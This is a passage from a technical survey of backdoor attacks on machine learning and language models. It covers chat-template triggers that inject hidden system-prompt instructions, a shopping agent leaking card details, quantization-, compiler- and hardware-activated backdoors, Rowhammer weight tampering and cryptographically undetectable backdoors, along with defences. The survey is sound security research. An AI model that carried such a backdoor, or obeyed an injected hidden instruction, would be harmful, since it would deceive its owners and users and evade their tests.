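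Huang and colleagues tested a more deliberate approach in 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. Between the two steps, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload in some cases. When the attacker had planted several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger at intermediate layers of one cleaned model, although the model no longer acted on it.

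### Tampering with the training computation

An attacker who takes part in training can tamper with the arithmetic instead of the data. An outside company that does all of a client's training could even use cryptography to plant a backdoor that is provably hard to detect. Splitting the work among several companies looks safer. In secure multi-party computation, several servers train a model together on data that none of them can read. The protocol splits each number into random-looking pieces that add up to it, such as 52 and −45 for 7, and gives each server one piece.

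Many of these protocols are only passively secure, meaning they protect the data as long as every server follows the rules. Protocols that also withstand a server that breaks the rules need more computation and communication. A common argument for passive security is that an established company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating, because testing the model would reveal the damage.

In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) showed that a server can cheat without causing visible damage. In nearly all passively secure protocols, a dishonest server can add an error ε of its choice to the result of a multiplication, turning x·y into x·y + ε, though it must choose ε without seeing x or y. This is enough to manipulate training because training depends on products. In a simple linear model, the gradient for each weight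 is the model's error multiplied by one feature of the example, so adding ε shifts that gradient by exactly the amount the attacker wants.

For linear models, the attacker trains a similar model on their own data, calculates the gradient that a poisoned example would produce in it, and adds that gradient to the real training. This doesn't work for neural networks, because two networks that behave alike can have completely different weights. For these, the attacker uses the single-neuron attack without seeing the network. They pick one neuron, push its incoming weights towards the trigger and its outgoing weight towards the target category, and override whatever the neuron did before.

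The backdoors worked almost every time. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.3% for the linear models and 4% for the neural networks, so the test meant to deter cheating would probably miss it. Jagielski and colleagues used small models and simulated the protocols instead of running them, and a large language model would be a much harder target for an attacker working blind. A dishonest server can also help someone who has poisoned the data. On one dataset of hospital records, an attack using a few poisoned examples succeeded 8% of the time without the server's help and every time with it, at the same model accuracy.

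A protocol with active security would stop the added errors, but it guarantees only that the servers carry out the agreed calculation. If a data owner contributes poisoned examples, the servers will still train on them.

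## Attacks outside the weights: templates, compression, compilers and chips

All the backdoors described so far are in the model's weights, whether an attacker edited them or training produced them. An owner who runs a downloaded model also depends on the other contents of its file, the program that compresses it, the compiler that translates it for a particular chip, and the chip itself. An attacker can tamper with any of these without changing the weights. Other attacks change the weights so that the model misbehaves only after compression, after compilation or on one kind of machine, and tests under any other conditions find nothing wrong.

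### Chat templates

A language model reads a single stream of tokens. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into that stream, marking where each message begins and whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or the model. The software that runs the model executes the template before every reply. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations, so they can do much more than format messages.

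GGUF, a widely used file format for quantized models, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. Developers usually publish only full-precision weights, and other people make most of the GGUF files that users download. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, the group behind BadEngram, studied what such a redistributor could do by changing only the template. The attacker adds fewer than ten lines, which check the latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the added lines put the attacker's instruction at the top of the system prompt, where the user never sees it.

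Let T(m) be the text that the clean template builds from a conversation m, and T′(m) the text from the altered one. Then

T′(m) = T(m) if m does not contain the trigger, and

T′(m) = the attacker's instruction followed by T(m) if it does.

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it did before the attack. The attack therefore satisfies the ε-Δ definition with ε = 0 on any validation set that lacks the trigger phrase, apart from the randomness in how language models choose words. A template attack gets this guarantee from a single "if" statement, while the one-neuron attack needed a latent space with many dimensions to come close.

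Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a polite request for precision and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B got only 0.2% right. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest. In another experiment, the models put the attacker's web address in their replies 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in an invisible comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger. The group repeated the tests with only three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models. The results barely changed, as expected, since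 every engine executes the same template.

The attack also worked on agents. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. The trigger was the wording of a checkout form, so nobody had to type a special phrase. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack success rate was 60.9% for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to its long reasoning, not to any safety property. The model sometimes ran out of tokens before acting, which supports their explanation, but in other failed attacks it kept to the user's task, as an owner would want.

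Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they mark or filter untrusted text and the template writes into the trusted part of the prompt. One defence cut the success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% on a second benchmark, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Hugging Face's security scan did not flag the poisoned template, because the scan checks for malware and unsafe code and the template contains only ordinary text and standard commands. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses the template to put a hidden instruction into the system prompt of chat models that classify text.

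A template is much easier to inspect than a weight matrix. An owner can compare it line by line with the one the developer published, or log the full text the template builds, not just what the user typed. Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical at scale because many organizations have good reasons to customize their templates. But they counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, few enough for a small team to read.

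The attacker also has to compromise on how common the trigger phrase is, because one common enough to appear in inputs without the attacker's help may come up in the owner's tests.

### The rest of the package

A GGUF file can also carry data that the software never loads. The start of the file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and the software loads only those ranges. An attacker can therefore append a whole program after the last block, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Safetensors, another common format, prevents this because its loader rejects files with unaccounted-for bytes. The appended program doesn't affect the model's answers, so testing them can't reveal it. The program does nothing until someone runs it, but a poisoned template can make the model print the command to do so. Düzgün found files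 that did this on Hugging Face in November 2026.

Besides the model file, an application has a wrapper, which is the code that builds prompts and formats answers, and configuration files that hold the wrapper's settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split between the wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the configuration file contains two strings of digits that look meaningless. One is a code computed from the marker with a secret key, and the other is a fingerprint of the wrapper's text. The wrapper recomputes both and, if they match the stored strings, changes the model's answer before the user sees it. The configuration file contains no visible trigger, and to someone who reads only the wrapper, the comparison looks like an integrity check.

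Arif and colleagues tried this with 15 models. In the main test of five, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers, and in 68% to 82% after various scanners and filters. The mechanism doesn't involve the model, so it also worked with GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model that the wrapper reached over the internet. The percentages mostly measure whether the added text survived later formatting. All the payloads were harmless stand-ins. Adding a banner or a disclaimer always worked, but reordering recommendations worked only 17.5% of the time, because few answers contained a suitable list.

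The attack has two practical weaknesses. First, it doesn't depend on what the user types, so once active it affects every suitable answer and would show up in a test of the finished application. Second, someone has to supply the secret key on the machine where the application runs. An outsider who can only publish files can't do that, so the attack suits an insider better than the malicious publisher Arif and colleagues describe. Signing the complete package would block the attack, which a check of the weights alone would miss.

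### Models that turn bad when compressed

Many users quantize a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values, so a range of full-precision weights rounds to the same value. An attacker can choose weights within these ranges so that the published model behaves well until someone quantizes it.

Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, do this in three steps. They first train a model to misbehave, then work out the range of values for each weight that would round to the same result. Finally, they train the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The published model is harmless, but the misbehaviour returns when its weights are rounded.

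For example, suppose quantization rounds to the nearest whole number, and the attacker wants a ReLU neuron to have the malicious weights 2 and −1 after rounding. The neuron's threshold is 5, which rounding leaves unchanged. Any first weight between 1.5 and 2.5 rounds to 2, and any second weight between −1.5 and −0.5 rounds to −1. The attacker can therefore choose 1.55 and −1.45, which are almost equal in magnitude before rounding, but after it the first is twice as large as the second.

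| Version of the neuron | Weights | Weighted sum for the inputs (10, 10) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious original | 2 and −1 | 10 | 5 |
| Published model | 1.55 and −1.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Published model after rounding | 2 and −1 | 10 | 5 |

Real quantization uses much finer steps, so each weight can move less, but small changes to many weights add up. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues' model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, a figure the attacker could advertise, but less than 3% of the time after compression with a standard 8-bit method.

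The original attack works only if the ranges are known in advance. They are harder to determine for some GGUF formats, because the software chooses the permitted values by optimizing over a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. *Mind the Gap* (2025) instead quantizes the model, measures how far each weight moved and uses that to estimate a safe range. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF data types. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) also plants the harmful behaviour and then removes it, but uses a different training method. It targets one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

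Dabholkar and colleagues found that quantization broke many of the backdoors that their agents had built by hand. But attackers who plan for quantization can use it as the trigger, so that the harmful behaviour appears in ordinary use without any special input. An owner who tests the full-precision model, or relies on its published scores, and then deploys a quantized version can easily miss the attack. An owner who tests the quantized model for code security has a good chance of noticing that almost none of its code is secure.

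### Extra operations in the model's graph

Running a model requires both its weights and its computational graph, the list of operations that combine the weights, such as multiplications, additions and activation functions. Some file formats store the graph alongside the weights. An attacker who edits the graph can add operations that recognize a trigger and change the result.

*ShadowLogic* (2025) demonstrates an attack that adds operations to the computational graphs of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. When a prompt starts with a certain phrase, these operations add a fixed vector inside the model that suppresses refusals of harmful requests. The attack success rate was above 60%, lower than for the best weight edits. Comparing only the weights with a clean copy would miss the change. Fine-tuning would not necessarily remove it, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights and leaves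 the added operations in place. An inspector who compared the graph with the published architecture would find the added operations.

### Compilers

A compiler translates a model's computational graph into instructions for a particular processor. An attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor during this translation, which leaves no trace of it in the training data, the weights or the graph.

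*ImpNet* (2022) reports a backdoor of this kind with a 100% attack success rate and no loss of accuracy on image and language models. For comparison, it lists average success rates of 92.7% for BadNets and 89.1% for an earlier backdoor in the architecture of image classifiers. Because the compiler inserts the trigger detector directly, the attacker doesn't have to rely on training to produce one.

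The compiled program is hard to inspect. Compiled versions of BERT, a language model, had the same overall structure with and without the backdoor, but the backdoored version had about 600 extra lines in a section of 12,000. *ImpNet* concludes that finding such a backdoor in the compiled model is intractable in general but possible for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works. An owner with a trusted compiler could compile the same model again and compare the two versions' outputs on the same inputs, though the outputs would differ only if an input contained the trigger.

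An attacker may not need to corrupt the compiler. Uncorrupted compilers also reorder and combine operations to make the model run faster, and the order can affect the result because computers round after most operations. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

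Real differences are far smaller, and developers normally ignore them because the compiled model still gives the same answers on their tests. But if a model's two highest scores are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is higher. *on trusting semantic level trust*, a blog post by dyb about research on compiled models, describes deviations between a millionth and a trillionth. It also describes natural triggers, which are inputs that nobody planted but that ordinary compilation could make effective. A search reportedly found them in 31 of 100 popular Hugging Face models, so an unexpected change after compilation does not prove an attack.

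*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* shows how an attacker can exploit these differences in language models without altering the compiler or the hardware. In one version, compilation changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs. In the other, it activates a universal trigger that works on any input but has no effect on the uncompiled model. The average success rate was 90% across four models and four tasks, with accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. The universal trigger is harder for an owner to find than a quantization attack, because it shows up only if the owner tests the compiled model on inputs that happen to include the trigger.

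### Numerical differences between machines

The same rounding differences occur between processors. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) exploits them by adding two small sets of trained weights to Qwen3-4B. One set exaggerates the numerical differences between machines until they form a recognizable signature. The other links the signature of a chosen machine to the harmful behaviour. Eisenbarth demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA graphics processors, Google's AI chips and two ARM server processors. In a case study, the model wrote code with exploitable flaws on the chosen platform and was harmless elsewhere. An attacker could therefore target the customers of one cloud provider while reviewers on other hardware find nothing.

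In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to an altered Qwen model and sent it the same greeting twice. The agent opened the calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. The weight files were identical, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

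The trick relies on numbers very close to zero. The model stores its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose normal positive numbers start at 2⁻¹²⁶. The format can represent smaller ones, down to 2⁻¹³³, in a special form called subnormal. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, on both machines. The A100 gave the correct result every time, and the Mac always gave zero.

Inside the model, the function silu can produce values this small; for example, silu(−94) is about −2⁻¹²⁹. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), a neuron with such a value stays active on the A100 and switches off on the Mac. The altered weights then have to magnify the value that survives on the A100, because it would otherwise be negligible next to the ordinary numbers in a feature vector.

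In the first of two experiments with the gate, CertiK altered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct so that it stopped refusing requests when the gate was open. According to *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026), the original model refused all 20 chosen requests on both machines. The altered model still refused them on the Mac, but on the A100 none of its 20 replies contained the usual wording of a refusal. With 18 further requests, that wording appeared in 17 replies on the Mac and none on the A100. Antipov points out that a reply without a refusal doesn't always carry out the request, so these figures may overstate the harm.

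The second experiment used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reversed the roles of the machines. CertiK first trained the model to generate a calculator request, then trained the gate to suppress it. The gate was open on the A100 and suppressed the request, but it was closed on the Mac, so the request went through. The difference persisted with other inference engines.

The production server and the test machine held identical files, so comparing them would not have revealed the tampering. Comparing the file with Qwen's original release would have shown that the weights had changed, but an owner who thought the model was fine-tuned would have expected a difference. CertiK therefore recommends testing a model on the machine where it will run, and again after any change of hardware, drivers or inference engine.

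### A backdoor split between model and chip

Makers of small devices such as cameras often want a chip designed for one neural network, because such a chip uses less power than a general-purpose processor. They may send their model to an outside company that designs or manufactures the chip, and that company can alter both the model and the chip.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. The model's part of the backdoor only signals that the trigger, a square of 3 by 3 pixels, is in the picture. The attacker changes one neuron in the first layer so that it ignores all other pixels and gives a positive output only when the square is there. The neuron has almost no effect on the model's answer, so on an ordinary chip the model classifies pictures correctly with or without the trigger.

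The altered chip has two small extra circuits. One reads only the bit that records whether that neuron's result is positive or negative. If the result is positive, the other circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen category. Computers store such numbers in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent that sets the scale, so the circuit only has to add to the exponent. Adding 3, for example, multiplies a score by 2³, turning 2.5 into 20.

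A defender might examine every neuron in the first layer, so Amgain and colleagues also built a version with three neurons in randomly chosen layers. This version acts only if all three output unusually large values at once. The attacker needs about 100 sample pictures to set it up.

| Pictures | Largest loss of accuracy | Attack success rate, ordinary chip | Altered chip, one neuron | Altered chip, three neurons |
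|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.4 points | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 1.0 points | 0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1.8 points | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 2.8 points | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

Moving the payload to the chip makes HAMLOCK's triggered pictures harder to detect than those in Cao and colleagues' attack, which also starts from a first-layer neuron that sees only the patch. Two methods that look for triggered inputs from inside the model recognized 81% to 100% of the triggered pictures in Cao and colleagues' attack, but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. These methods look for signs that a picture is pushing the model towards a wrong answer, and under HAMLOCK the model gives the right one. Two methods that examine a model for backdoors found neither attack. Fine-tuning left HAMLOCK's one-neuron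 version fully effective. Including triggered pictures in the training didn't help, because the model was already labelling them correctly.

The finished device misclassifies triggered pictures, and an owner who knew the trigger could demonstrate this immediately. Without that knowledge, the owner is again using a secret validation set to look for an unknown trigger. Two detectors that Amgain and colleagues ran on the complete system, using only its inputs and outputs, also performed close to chance. An attacker could make testing even less useful by designing the circuits to activate only under a combination of conditions, or only after months in service.

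The evidence about the hardware is weaker than the evidence about the model. Amgain and colleagues designed the circuits with commercial tools and estimated their size and power use, but they didn't manufacture a chip. They argue that inspecting the chip would be impractical, but they didn't test this. The extra circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. Their power use was negligible in two of the three designs but reached 3.4% with three neurons in the third, which had a particularly compact layout. An inspector might notice this, and makers of small devices want compact layouts. The attack also requires a custom chip, and Amgain and colleagues exclude the general-purpose processors that run most large language models.

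### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the owner has loaded them from a clean file. A technique called Rowhammer does this without write access to them, by reading certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used the Rowhammer attack on a graphics processor's memory. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that flipping a single bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can do this much damage when it is part of a weight's exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768, which overwhelms everything else the layer computes.

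This is sabotage rather than a stealth attack, because any test would reveal it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would have to flip particular bits so that the model answers normally except when a trigger produces the payload. Rowhammer gives much less control, because the attacker can flip only bits that happen to be vulnerable. Amgain and colleagues describe such physical attacks as unreliable and note that the attacks require access while the system is running.

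Later Rowhammer attacks matter more for stealth because they can give an attacker ordinary write access. Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that for a year Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that overcomes this protection on workstation processors and gains full control of the host computer. With that control, an intruder can edit the loaded weights as precisely as any attacker in the earlier experiments, without depending on lucky bit flips.

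The security company Eclypsium demonstrated such edits in October 2026, remotely altering a model's weights on an Nvidia platform in less than a minute, according to 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. In a second demonstration, it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. These targeted changes would be much harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy, but the report gives no results on ordinary questions, so it isn't clear whether the model would still have passed its owner's tests. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

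Inspecting the checkpoint on disk would miss any change that exists only in memory, and so would tests that the owner ran before the change. But the attacker has to repeat the change each time the owner reloads the model from a clean file.

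## Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

The detectors tested against HAMLOCK, the backdoor split between a model and a chip, did little better than guessing, but a better detector might still catch it. Attackers can instead use cryptography to build a backdoor that provably evades every efficient detector, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few low-order digits, and it can sell this service to applicants. Here a trigger is any input that the key holder has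 adjusted, rather than one particular picture or phrase.

### Three standards of stealth

The ε-Δ definition only requires the altered model to pass one fixed validation set. Under black-box undetectability, an inspector can query the model on any inputs and choose each one based on earlier answers. Under white-box undetectability, the inspector can also read every weight and, in the 2022 paper, the training data.

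Both of these stricter standards rely on computational indistinguishability. Imagine that someone tosses a coin and gives an inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. An inspector who guesses will be right half the time, and the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can do noticeably better. Formally, let A be any efficient program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored". The difference

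|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|

must then be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

The one-neuron attack of 2020 doesn't meet the white-box standard, because an inspector who finds the added neuron can read the direction of the trigger's feature vector from its weights.

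### A digital signature as the trigger

A simple backdoor could check whether the low-order digits of an input contain a password. A tester who can only send queries would almost never guess a 128-bit password. But anyone who read the weights could find the password, and anyone who saw one triggered input could copy it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues solve both problems with a digital signature scheme, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching verification key can check a signature but can't produce one for a new message.

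The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the original classifier F and divides every input into three parts. Most of the input is the message w, one bit y encodes the answer the attacker wants, and the remaining bits σ leave room for a signature. The backdoored classifier G then works as follows:

G(w, y, σ) = the answer encoded by y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and

G(w, y, σ) = F(w, y, σ) otherwise.

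To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the attacker could store these bits in the lowest bits of 513 of them, changing each value by at most one level out of 256.

A tester who found an input on which F and G disagree would have forged a signature. Queries therefore can't expose the backdoor, even if the tester can compare both models' answers. Reading the weights doesn't help to find a trigger either, because they contain only the verification key. It does reveal that there is a backdoor, because an inspector can easily discover the signature checker, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out.

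This construction works on any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Fine-tuning would often leave the checker intact. It rejects every input without a valid signature even if one of its weights changes slightly, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that an attacker can protect a whole network this way by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight has no effect on the answer, so every gradient is zero. The proof assumes neurons with yes-or-no outputs and a training loss that depends only on the model's answers. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, would still change the network's weights.

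### Tampering with the random numbers

To get past an inspector who reads the weights, an attacker needs weights that honest training could have produced. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a method that trains only part of a network. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The classifier's answer is the sign of

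Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution, bᵢ is a random shift and wᵢ is a trained weight.

The dishonest trainer follows this method exactly, except that they pick a secret vector s and draw each random gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an input triggers the backdoor because it shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a shift of 3.5 turns changes cos(2π × 0.1), which is 0.81, to cos(2π × 3.6), which is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, whatever the trained weights are, and the classifier gives the opposite answer unless the sum was almost zero.

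The hidden weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know s. They fall into thin, evenly spaced layers only along the direction of s, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Detecting the layers would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Bruna and co-workers proved that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable if even quantum computers can't solve those lattice problems efficiently. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

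Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for a hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It is hard to detect if sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. Here, sparse PCA means finding a few coordinates that together vary slightly more than chance would explain.

Unlike a signature, the key s is easy to steal. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker adds s can subtract one from the other and then trigger the backdoor on any input. The attacker also has to choose between small changes and strong secrecy. If an input has 10,000 values, the attacker could use a key that changes only 100 of them, but the lattice problem would then have about 100 dimensions, far fewer than current encryption standards use.

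A company training a model could give its client a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled the random numbers used in training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts this backdoor construction into practice.

### A robust model and its backdoored double

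Some training methods aim to produce classifiers that have no adversarial examples. Suppose one succeeded perfectly. An attacker could add a signature backdoor to the resulting classifier, giving every input an adversarial example a few hundred bits away. No efficient test that relied on queries could tell this classifier from the robust one, so any such test that never passed a vulnerable classifier would have to fail the robust one as well.

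Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, and they stress that it applies to any robust training method developed in future. That is true of certificates that rely on queries. An inspector who can read the weights would see the signature checker, so the argument blocks certificates based on weights only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, as it does for random Fourier features. That backdoor still works if a certifiably robust method trains the output layer, because the attack reverses the features before they reach it.

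### Obfuscated networks and language models

The 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors are possible in models in general. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that they are possible if the supplier obfuscates its models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting its designs or its training data.

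The method needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, iO turns them into versions that no efficient program can tell apart. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

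The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the supplier picks a secret 128-bit seed and stores only the 256-bit string the generator produces from it. The backdoor activates if the lowest bits of an input contain a seed that produces the stored string.

The proof compares this backdoor with one whose stored string is truly random. No efficient program can tell the two strings apart. But there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces the random string, and that backdoor can never open. A circuit with a backdoor that never opens computes the same function as the clean circuit, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. An inspector therefore can't tell a model with the working backdoor from a clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues also require a digital signature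 in the input, so that people who have seen triggered inputs can't make new ones.

Text has no lowest bits to change, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. The delivered model contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and a prompt with the hidden seed switches it from the honest one to the malicious one. This version has no signature, so anyone who learns the seed can reuse it.

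| Backdoor | Models it covers | What the inspector can use | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
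| Obfuscated network | Any network that the supplier obfuscates after training | Weights | One-way functions and iO exist |
| Obfuscated language model | Any language model that the supplier obfuscates after training | Weights | One-way functions, iO and a steganographic function exist |

### From the theorems to real models

Developers don't usually build models in these ways. Ordinary training starts with random weights but then adjusts all of them, so the random-features proofs don't apply to the trained model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that those proofs need a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean model looks like for both the inspector and the attacker. The weights of a pre-trained model follow no known distribution, so the attacker has nothing comparable to imitate.

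Several papers from 2026 try to close this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* aims to extend the cryptographic guarantees to pre-trained image classifiers. It also describes earlier backdoors in transformer language models. No efficient tester can trigger these backdoors, even with the weights, but they are not fully undetectable in the white-box setting. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies a stricter, statistical standard, under which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell clean and backdoored models apart.

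The obfuscation result covers any training method, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes iO as still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Their guarantee is that a backdoored obfuscated network is hard to distinguish from a clean obfuscated one, so a buyer who had ordered an ordinary network could refuse one made of converted logic gates. Adding noise to the input or correcting the typos in a prompt would disable these triggers, although an attacker who expected this could design others.

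All the assumptions in the table are unproven, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of the underlying problems would invalidate the guarantee that depends on it. An algorithm that beat today's best but still took longer than polynomial time would not. For n = 10,000, a running time of 2^√n is about 10³⁰ steps, while n³ is only 10¹². Faster algorithms could still force attackers to use longer keys. They would not affect a statistical guarantee, because it doesn't rely on the inspector's lack of computing power.

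### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function f from some class, such as all decision trees below a certain size. A trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker replaces f with another function from the same class that must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

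With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses the labeled sample to predict the answer on the input in question, and checks whether the suspect function agrees. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and goes by the majority. If d is 1,000 and the attacker alters one answer in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

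The general version of this method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Only about one input in a million reaches a given leaf that comes after 20 questions. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore needs leaves that come after many questions. A random input seldom reaches such a leaf in the original tree, so the defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there were too many.

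For circuits of polynomial size, by contrast, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker can obfuscate the altered function so well that even a defender who is given the trigger can't recognize it as the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network. A method might still protect networks produced by ordinary training, and Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation in their proof.

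They hope to find defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the question count does for trees. An example by Thomas Read shows why this is difficult. A defence could flag any input that sends an unusual combination of values to some gate in a logic formula. Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, so no combination is unusual.

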